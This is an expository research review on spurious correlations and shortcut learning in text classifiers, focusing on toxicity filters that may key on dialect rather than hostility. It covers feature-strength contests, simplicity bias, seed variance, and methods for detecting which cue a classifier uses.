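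The origin of the link between dialect and toxicity also affects what a developer should require of the filter. Veitch and colleagues prove this for predictors whose output would stay the same if only the unwanted property changed. Suppose moderators label comments after reading them. If a common cause links dialect to toxicity, such a filter must flag the same share of comments in the dialect as outside it. If the link comes purely from selection, the filter must instead flag equal shares inside and outside the dialect among comments with the same label. These two requirements generally conflict, so a developer who is wrong about the origin may enforce the wrong one.

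A linear head on a frozen embedding is vulnerable to cues of all three origins. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested each kind on datasets of book reviews, news articles and film plots. For the cue produced by the label, they inserted words that matched the label in 70 percent of one half of the training texts and 90 percent of the other half, then reversed the link in the test texts. In all nine combinations of cue and dataset, the ordinary head scored 7 to 58 percentage points lower than one trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises reliance on cues whose link to the label varies between data sources. The cues were strong and mostly artificial, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over to ordinary data.

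### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should provide any information about the label. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader considers the context. The paper calls a task a "competency problem" if every label is equally likely given any single word.

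Real datasets depart from this standard, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as biased collection. Someone draws texts from a balanced pool, and whenever a text containing "amazing" has a negative label, discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the texts with "amazing", the share with a positive label then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.18, the share is 55 percent. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 55 percent and only makes the bias easier to detect. In 100 texts with the word, 55 percent is one standard error from an even split, which could easily be chance, but in 10,000 texts it is ten standard errors away.

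Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, another dataset for natural language inference, and found a very large number of such words. Even "for" and "to" were associated with the label for pairs in which one sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the other. When they gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as input, words strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly associated words did.

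Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" are both correlated with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

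Eisenstein also shows that words can predict labels without any bias in the usual sense. In his toy language, each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If 90 percent of positive reviews and 70 percent of negative ones don't negate the verb, adjectives such as "delicious" occur in 90 percent of the positive reviews ("was delicious") and 30 percent of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a review containing such an adjective is positive 75 percent of the time.

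For no word to be informative, half of the positive reviews would have to use phrases like "wasn't disappointing", half of the negative ones would have to use phrases like "wasn't delicious", and reviewers would have to like pizza and sushi equally. Even then, adding "not" or changing the adjective could reverse a review's sentiment. So whether a word is correlated with the label doesn't establish whether it matters to the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations takes knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

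The two sides have partly different aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for a working toxicity filter, since there is no reason to make the filter ignore insults just because they predict toxicity. But Gardner and colleagues' point about data collection still applies to dialect, because collecting more comments from a biased source won't remove the bias.

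Joshi and colleagues distinguish between necessary and sufficient cues, which matters for social dimensions. A cue's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label produces the original label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A good classifier should ignore the director's name but take "not" into account. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary cues like this from a model's internal representation, its performance fell substantially.

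In a toxicity filter, dialect is like the director's name, since rewriting a friendly comment in a different dialect doesn't make it hostile. In a fairness classifier, unpleasantness is more like "not". It doesn't determine on its own whether convicting a man is fair, but it matters, because convicting an innocent man is unfair and acquitting him would be fair. Evidence that a fairness classifier responds to valence therefore doesn't show that it uses a shortcut, unless there is also evidence that it ignores the other facts on which fairness depends, such as whether the man was guilty.

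## What decides which dimension is learned?

If hostility and dialect both fit a filter's training labels, the labels don't determine which one the filter ends up relying on. The outcome could depend on regular properties of the cues and the training method, which would let a developer predict it, or it could depend on chance. There is evidence for both. The outcome is highly predictable when one cue is much stronger than the other, but repeated fine-tuning on the same data can produce classifiers that have similar scores and follow different rules.

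### Contests between features

In August 2026, researchers set 37 text features against each other in pairs. Each feature has two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, the researchers could combine both features in the same passage. They trained on each of these pairs twice, once with each direction of correlation, for a total of 1,326 contests.

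In one contest, every text labelled X was Spanish and contained code, and every text labelled Y was English prose. As in the example of hostility and dialect, two of the four combinations were missing, and the researchers used these, Spanish prose and English text with code, as the test. A classifier that labels the Spanish prose X and the English text with code Y has learned to tell the languages apart, and one that does the opposite has learned to detect code. A language model wrote the passages on the same topics for both labels, so that topic could not predict the label, and another model checked that each passage had the intended features.

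The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on each contest. They also trained a linear head on the frozen model's internal activations, averaged over the passage. They call this second classifier a probe, but it is also the kind that Izzidien and colleagues worried about.

To score a contest, the researchers used log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50 percent and rises with confidence. The margin of feature A over feature B is the log-odds of the label that A points to, averaged over the two test cells. The researchers then looked for one number per feature, its strength $s$, such that

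$$\text{margin of A over B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with one number per player and the difference between two players predicting the result.

Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose a 99 percent chance of being X and English code a 90 percent chance of being Y. Language points to both of these labels. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 2.2, so language beats code by 3.4. If language has a strength of 5.0, code has 1.6. If code beats sycophancy by 1.0 in another contest, sycophancy has 0.6, and language should beat sycophancy by 4.4, or about 99 percent confidence, in a contest that nobody has run yet. (These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.)

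The researchers tested such predictions by fitting the strengths to every pair except one and then predicting the winner of the remaining pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner for the left-out pair | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| A beats C, if A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with strengths in four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

If classifiers learned one of two perfectly correlated cues at random, the first two rows would be around 50 percent. They are not, so for these features the outcome was far from random.

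The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t"), both of which affect nearly every word of a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Harmfulness became more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the others gained less. The 37 features don't include dialect or the writer's gender, age or class. Still, the ranking suggests that a classifier meant to learn what a text does to people may instead learn how it is written.

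### Why a linear head follows the larger shift

For the linear head, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let $m$ be the average embedding of all passages. Suppose a passage's embedding shifts from $m$ by $u$ if it is Spanish or $-u$ if it is English, and by a further $v$ if it is code or $-v$ if it is prose. Spanish code is then at $m+u+v$ and English prose at $m-u-v$.

With a strong penalty on large weights, the head's weight vector points roughly from the average of one class to the average of the other, which is the direction $u+v$. Spanish prose sits at $m+u-v$, so relative to the boundary its score is proportional to

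$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2$$

If $u$ has length 3 and $v$ has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the head follows language. A feature's strength is therefore roughly the square of how far it moves the embedding. Real features don't add up exactly, but the measured shifts predicted the heads' strengths well.

The calculation suggests that a developer could check a toxicity filter with a linear head before training anything, by measuring how far dialect and hostility each move the embedding. If dialect moves it further and the two always occur together in the training comments, the head will probably rely mostly on dialect.

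With fine-tuning, cue strength had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the shifts averaged over the passage, because a short cue, such as a planted random string, could be much stronger than expected from its average shift. The correlation was 0.85 with shifts measured at the final position, where the model is about to give its answer. The researchers suspect that fine-tuned models use attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on particular words, to find short cues wherever they occur.

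### What the strengths don't explain

Developers usually know which feature they want, so the researchers tried naming it in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contain. This moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, although it weakened a few features that were already very strong. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying. It hardly affected the linear heads, even though the instruction came before the passage, so the model could take it into account when processing the passage. Naming a feature evidently changes a model's answer more than how it represents the text.

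Making the weaker feature more intense also shifted fine-tuned models more than linear heads, by an average of 3.7 in log-odds across features compared with 0.22. For example, fine-tuned models could shift noticeably when every sentence of a passage was an outrageous lie, rather than only one or two of them.

In some pairs, the feature the model learned depended on the direction of the correlation. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Sycophancy and hedging showed the same kind of reversal. A formula with one strength per feature can't account for these reversals, and the researchers found no explanation. Nearly all of them occurred in fine-tuning, which fits the calculation above, since replacing $v$ with $-v$ leaves $|u|^2-|v|^2$ unchanged.

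The researchers also filled in a third cell, labelled according to the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth. The classifier then learned the intended feature in 69 percent of cases, but it failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Even data that rule out the stronger feature as a complete explanation may not be enough to make a classifier learn the intended one.

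A person designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up estimates about an 80 percent chance that its overall account is correct and more than a 50 percent chance that at least one conclusion is wrong. It identifies the generated passages as the main concern. This seems right, because a feature's strength depends partly on how strongly the model that wrote the passages expressed it.

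### Predictivity and availability

In the contests, both features predicted the training labels perfectly, but in most real data one cue is more reliable than the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies this second case. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, the share of training examples in which it points to the right label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

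Researchers built artificial datasets with an intended cue that was right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was equally or less reliable. Each input was a list of 100 numbers containing both cues, and they made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. When the two cues were equally reliable, neural networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable. Deeper networks relied more heavily on the shortcut.

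Hermann and colleagues derived that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, the cue with the larger product $a\mu$ has more influence. Here $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. That is a small advantage, but the theory relies on several approximations and the networks in the experiments differed from the simplified one, so 1.24 is only a rough threshold.

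Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models have almost no such bias, which seems to contradict the August 2026 results. This is probably because the two cues sometimes disagreed in their data. A linear model can then estimate from the examples how much weight to give each cue, and if a cue's numbers are twice as large, it can compensate by halving the weight. When the cues always agree, the examples don't determine how to divide the weight between them, and the penalty on large weights makes the model rely more on the cue with larger numbers. A linear head is therefore least trustworthy when the cues never disagree in its training data.

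All this evidence comes from images and lists of numbers. The August 2026 experiments are more relevant to text, but they did not vary predictivity and availability independently.

### A preference for simple rules

Calling a cue "available" explains little if the only evidence is that models use it, so the explanation needs a property that can be measured beforehand. One candidate is the size of the shift in the embedding. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) proposes another, how well a simple probe can read the cue from an untrained network. That study also found that networks sometimes used an easier cue over a more predictive one. Training suppressed the unused cue, though a probe could often still partly recover it.

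Many researchers describe the pattern as a simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, but they don't agree on what "simple" means. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists definitions based on, among other things, the number of parameters a rule needs, the number of straight pieces in its boundary and the length of its shortest description, and expects most of them to be correlated in practice.

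Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to explain training, which in their account acts like a search for the shortest message that conveys both a rule and the labels the rule gets wrong. In an invented example, the rule "flag the dialect" takes 20 bits to describe and "flag hostility" takes 200. If the dialect rule fits 95 percent of the labels and the hostility rule fits all of them, correcting the dialect rule takes about 0.29 bits per comment, so the hostility rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 630 comments. If the dialect rule fits every label, there is nothing to correct, and the hostility rule gives the longer message however much data there is. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

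More data doesn't always have this effect. Paren trained networks to report whether the number of ones in a hidden part of a string was odd or even, a rule that gets harder to learn as the string gets longer. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned well despite wrong labels but had difficulty learning the harder versions, even when these predicted the label perfectly. With a fixed number of training steps, giving them more distinct examples could slow learning enough to lower their final accuracy. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks, had more trouble with noise but improved steadily with more data. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) similarly finds that a transformer's bias towards simple functions can keep it from learning the correct rule when its inputs are noisy.

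*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks instead favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns just happen to be common. For social cues, both explanations predict the same result, because a cue like dialect can be both simpler and more frequent than hostility. A dialect can show in the spelling of half the words in a comment, whereas the comment's hostility may depend on how two words relate to each other. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by making the dialect cue rare but still easy to recognise.

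The bias also depends on design choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it mainly to the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input.

### What pretraining and the training objective add

A text classifier is usually built on a pretrained language model, so which features are easy for it to learn depends on what that model has already learned. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models favoured the grammatical rule only after pretraining on very large amounts of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues could predict how much a feature influenced a model from how easily a probe could extract it after pretraining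 and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained.

Language models can also classify without further training, using labelled examples in the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples that fitted two rules equally well, then tested them on 1,200 texts where the rules disagreed. When one of the rules was sentiment, both versions generally followed it rather than a rule based on length, punctuation or the subject of the review.

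By contrast, when Si and colleagues paired toxicity with the gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned in a comment, they found no clear preference for either. They warn against treating this as proof that the models are fair. A model that followed each rule half the time would score 50 percent, but so would one that had not learned the task and was guessing.

They also tried naming the intended feature in an instruction. Naming the less usual feature raised agreement with it by 24 percentage points in the version trained to follow instructions, but lowered it by 2 points in the version without that training. Even the instruction-trained version kept following sentiment when an instruction favoured punctuation, and it did the same in a separate test where half of the examples favoured punctuation. These models are now very old, but the August 2026 experiments also found that naming a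 feature can help and that it is less effective against strong features. In those experiments, examples in the prompt gave a ranking similar to that of fine-tuning (a rank correlation of about 0.63), with margins about a sixth as large. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) extends this work to text length.

What a model is trained to predict also affects which dimension it learns. Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the text is under each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, using film reviews that a language model had rewritten in young people's slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90 percent of the positive reviews were in slang and 90 percent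 of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English.

Both types reached about 90 percent accuracy overall. But on the worst of the four combinations of sentiment and style, BERT got about 27 percent right and a generative classifier based on GPT-2 got almost none. A generative classifier has to model everything about a text, including its style, so it is less able to ignore an unnecessary cue. BERT and GPT-2 differ in other ways, but Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks of nearly equal size trained on artificial data. The review experiment is especially relevant because slang is a cue to the writer's age.

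### Same data, different seed

A random number generator usually sets a classifier's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. If features fully determined which rule a classifier learns, changing the seed would not change the rule.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the linear head and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test examples.

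The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs where the words overlapped but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words occur will conclude that it does. Accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent across all such pairs, and from 0 to 66 percent on those with the subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues call the outcome of training "essentially arbitrary", since many different solutions reduce the loss equally well. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that used syntax and the models that matched words were in separate low-loss regions, so they were not slight variations on one solution.

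But the variation was limited to certain kinds of examples. The models behaved fairly consistently in five of the test's six main categories, and all 100 shared some shortcuts. No model got more than 4 percent right when the misleading pair reversed who did what in a passive sentence. This fits a finding from August 2026 that retraining sometimes changed which of two features a model learned. When the features were about equally strong, around 40 percent of the runs learned neither and gave nearly every text the same label. Chance seems to matter most when features are similar in strength, although nobody has measured feature strengths for McCoy and colleagues' sentences.

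Seeds also affect ordinary test scores, but the size of the effect varies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The researchers estimated that only 0.21 points reflected real differences in quality and that the rest came from which texts were in the test set. Real differences were about ten times as large for the larger model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. With only three runs, that estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Kasa and colleagues used a single seed for their experiments with BERT and GPT-2,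 so the exact gap between the two models is uncertain, though it appeared at every model size and strength of correlation.

Whether a toxicity filter removes a particular comment can depend on the random seed used in training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a toxicity model 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best publicly available model. They did the same with a second model and kept 16 of 20 versions.

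| | First model, 35 versions | Second model, 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The numbers in the first row depend partly on the number of versions, since each additional version is another chance for a disagreement. The second row doesn't have this problem. Together, the figures for the first model imply that on a typical disputed text, about 30 versions gave one verdict and 5 gave the other.

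Disagreement was more common for some targets of abuse than others. With the first model, at least two versions disagreed on about 35 percent of the texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 percent of those attacking women or men. With the second, disagreement was more than twice as common on texts attacking racial groups as on those attacking women or men. The versions also disagreed on some texts about which all human annotators agreed, so ambiguity in the texts can't explain all of the disagreement.

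The texts were unusually hard because several of the datasets exist to challenge toxicity models. The best public model was only 58 to 68 percent accurate on three of the four datasets, so disagreement on everyday comments may be lower. Gomez and colleagues also didn't test which cues their versions relied on. Some versions may have relied on which group a text mentions and others on how hostile the text is, but small random differences in scores close to the threshold would also produce conflicting classifications.

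## How can one tell which dimension a classifier uses?

To find out which cue a toxicity filter relies on, a developer could start with its test accuracy. Suppose the developer suspects dialect and has 1,000 labelled test comments, in which dialect and hostility mostly go together:

| | In the dialect | In the standard language |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 470 comments | 30 comments |
| **Friendly** | 30 comments | 470 comments |

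A filter that detects hostility but errs on 6 percent of comments of every kind would be right 94 percent of the time. So would a filter that flags all comments in the dialect and no others. Test accuracy can at most show that a filter doesn't rely on dialect alone. If the filter scored 97 percent, it would have to be using something besides dialect, though dialect could still be one of its cues.

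### Reading dialect from the filter's internal numbers

If a probe can predict a comment's dialect from the filter's activations, the filter encodes dialect, but perhaps only because the pretrained model it was built on already did.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can detect a property that is useless for a model's task. The researchers trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. Probes still told past from present in new sentences with 82.8 percent accuracy for the model trained on this data, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on mixed tenses. When a model of the same type started from random word embeddings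 instead of pretrained ones, the probe's accuracy fell to 61 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most of the information about tense therefore came from pretraining, and a toxicity filter could inherit information about dialect in the same way.

A high probe score may also reflect only the wording of the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal numbers. Classifiers that used just counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.92 to 0.98, almost as well as the probes. Dialect is also visible in spellings such as "iont", so a developer should compare any dialect probe with a baseline built from the same kind of counts.

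A model can encode information that it barely uses. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how the language model Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of demographic groups. In some parts of the model, differences between the groups' representations correlated with real differences in their survey answers, with a correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their error.

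For a linear head, a failed probe is more informative than a successful one. If no weighted sum of the embedding's numbers predicts dialect, the head's weighted sum can't predict it either.

### Highlighting words

Word attribution methods score how much each word contributed to a prediction. If "iont" gets the highest score in "iont trust him", the classifier may be reacting to dialect. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's embedding changes. LIME instead hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

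These methods can contradict each other. In an example from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score in a sentence from a film review, and two others gave it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted made-up words that determined the label in some of the training texts. They confirmed that the models had learned these shortcuts, then checked how often each method ranked the planted word first. These are the results for toxicity data with a single planted word, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word:

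| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 37% |
| Average of the gradient's components | 41–44% | 59% |
| Gradient times the word's embedding | 41% | 100% |
| LIME with 3,000 variations | 100% | 100% |

LIME did well here, but its score for BERT fell to 59 percent when the label depended on two words occurring in the same text. A developer could repeat this test on a copy of the filter before relying on any method's highlights.

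Even when highlights reliably show which words influenced a classifier, they don't show why. A filter might react to "iont" because it marks a dialect or because it is a rare spelling. In "I be tripping", the dialect marker is how the ordinary word "be" is used, and highlighting the word would barely convey that.

### Comparing groups and testing mismatches

Measuring accuracy for each group would distinguish the two filters. The hostility detector would get about 94 percent in all four cells of the table, whereas the dialect detector would get 100 percent in two cells and 0 percent in the other two. The lowest of these figures is called worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a BERT filter on CivilComments, a large dataset of online comments. It averaged 92.6 percent accuracy but got only 59 percent in the worst of 16 groups, defined by the label and by which of eight identities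 a comment mentions.

A low figure doesn't establish the cause, though. Hostile comments in the standard language might be subtler, or moderators might have labelled them less consistently. Figures for small groups are also imprecise. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's inference tests, the worst group had only 87 sentence pairs, so the margin of error on its 62 percent accuracy is about 10 points.

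A mismatch test deliberately includes many examples of the rare combinations. Here it would need several hundred friendly comments in the dialect and as many hostile ones in the standard language. Ravuru and Srivastava used the test on which McCoy and colleagues' BERT models had varied so much. In that test, two sentences share their words, but the second may not follow from the first. BERT scored 52 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 74 percent.

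The direction of a classifier's errors is more informative than their total number. In one category of sentence pairs, the conclusion repeats an unbroken part of the first sentence. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" is paired with "The actor danced". When the conclusion didn't follow in these pairs, BERT was right only 1.4 percent of the time. Random guessing would have scored far higher, so BERT must have been following some other rule quite consistently. Similarly, a filter that flags nearly all the friendly comments in the dialect and hardly any of the hostile ones outside it is relying on dialect or something closely tied to it.

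A mismatch test built from real comments doesn't show whether a classifier uses the dialect itself or something closely tied to it. Comments in the dialect may also be shorter, more informal or by younger writers.

### Changing one property at a time

A counterfactual edit changes a comment's dialect but keeps its meaning. If a toxicity filter gives "iont trust him" a higher probability of being toxic than "I don't trust him", the edit caused the difference. This is the strongest evidence that the filter uses dialect, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

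Researchers now often have a language model write the edits, but it tends to change more than they asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only whether a film review started with a vowel. The review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", was full of typos, and GPT-4o corrected those too. The review's score from a reward model, which rates texts by how much people are likely to prefer them, rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the rise had come from correcting the typos.

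Their solution is to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let $f$ be the filter's weighted sum, $x$ a comment in the dialect, $x_s$ its rewrite in the standard language and $x_d$ the rewrite of $x_s$ back into the dialect. The usual estimate of the effect of dialect is $f(x) - f(x_s)$, and the corrected one is

$$f(x_d) - f(x_s)$$

If dialect adds 1.5 to the sum and typos add 0.5, the usual estimate is 2.0. The corrected estimate is 1.5, because neither rewrite contains typos. When Reber and colleagues added more and more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, the usual estimate moved away from zero, while the corrected one stayed close to it.

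This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. That is doubtful for dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) points out that dialect varies together with register and formality. A rewrite into the standard language will probably make a comment more formal, and a rewrite into the dialect less formal, so their side effects don't cancel. If the change in formality is worth 0.3, the corrected estimate is 1.8 instead of 1.5. A developer could measure the effect of formality separately by making standard-language comments less formal without adding dialect.

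### UNMASK

The methods so far work best when somebody already suspects a particular cue. UNMASK, the program by Ravuru and Srivastava, also looks for suspects:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description.
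2. The program runs the code on 5,000 training examples. It keeps the cues that are clearly tied to a label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part, and selects the ten best.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts a cue's label too often on texts that contain the cue but have a different label.
4. GPT-4o edits the cue out of a text without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.

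UNMASK measures a classifier's use of a cue as the average change in the label's probability after the text is edited, $p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$. It counts the cue as used if the probability drops by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. A full run costs about $10.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and UNMASK narrowed them down to the ten cues mentioned earlier, nine of which it confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range:

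| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Effect on BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| The second sentence has a negation word | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| The sentences have opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
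| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

Sentence pairs with a negation word in the second sentence were contradictions 53 percent of the time (odds of 1.13 to 1), compared with 28 percent for other pairs (about 0.39 to 1). The resulting odds ratio of 2.86 describes only the data. (The paper's introduction gives this ratio for "never" alone, but the code covers 21 negation words.) Editing the negation out tests BERT itself, and doing so lowered the model's probability for "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 points.

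There is fairly good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa really differ on the three cues confirmed only for BERT, since both models received the same edited texts. But each cue had only 47 to 78 texts, so small effects on RoBERTa are still possible.

The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test on edited pairs for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava interpret as a sign that neither uses it. It seems more accurate to say that the test didn't confirm that they use it. There were only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and by Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation the test had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop of 7.4 points was also nearly as large as the one for negation.

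UNMASK tested 13 sentiment cues, mostly lists of words such as "stupid" and "terrible", across two datasets of film reviews and confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. But an edited review must still be negative, so it has to convey this in some other way, and a classifier that counts negative words of every kind might hardly react. Erasing the directions tied to these cues from BERT's representation lowered its accuracy on one of the datasets from 92 to 72 percent, so BERT evidently used sentiment words but didn't depend on any one list. For the same reason, removing "iont" from a comment full of other dialect spellings could leave the filter's prediction unchanged, so an edit should replace all of them together.

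### What the edits and the code miss

UNMASK confirmed all ten of its cues on CivilComments for both models. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. Insults are a legitimate cue, so a person still has to decide which confirmed cues are shortcuts. These figures overstate the effect of each cue, because GPT-4o usually removed several cues from a comment at once.

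Some edits changed the correct label. In a human check of 100 edits, the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 comments but only 45 of 50 inference pairs. In the borderline cases, GPT-4o had softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to 10 points, more than the 7.9-point drop for negation. The real distortion is probably smaller, because RoBERTa moved by less than 3 points on the edits for the three cues that only BERT used.

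A more basic limit is that UNMASK tests only cues that GPT-4o proposes and that a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes style and topic. They also ran the first two steps on six sets of preference data for reward models, and for one set, none of the 95 candidate cues survived. They couldn't tell whether that set contained no superficial cues or only ones that their code couldn't express.

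Code can detect some uses of dialect by looking for "iont" or for "I be" followed by a verb in "-ing", but a list of such patterns will miss many comments and catch some quotations and jokes. Condescension or blame would be much harder to detect this way, since both can occur without any typical words. A language model could label texts for such properties, but less reliably. Even on simple patterns that code can check, Qwen3-32B's labels matched the code's 94 percent of the time, and only 85 percent when a pattern combined two conditions.

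### Finding cues with sparse autoencoders

Another way to find cues is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active features out of a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, and nobody has to list the concepts beforehand.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features to a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. Their tool ranks features by how often they occur with a particular prediction or error. A developer could use it to list the features most common in friendly comments that the toxicity filter flags, and might find one that responds to dialect spellings. Five PhD students tried the tool on the news model and mostly liked it, but some complained that they couldn't interpret certain features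 or reproduce their behaviour.

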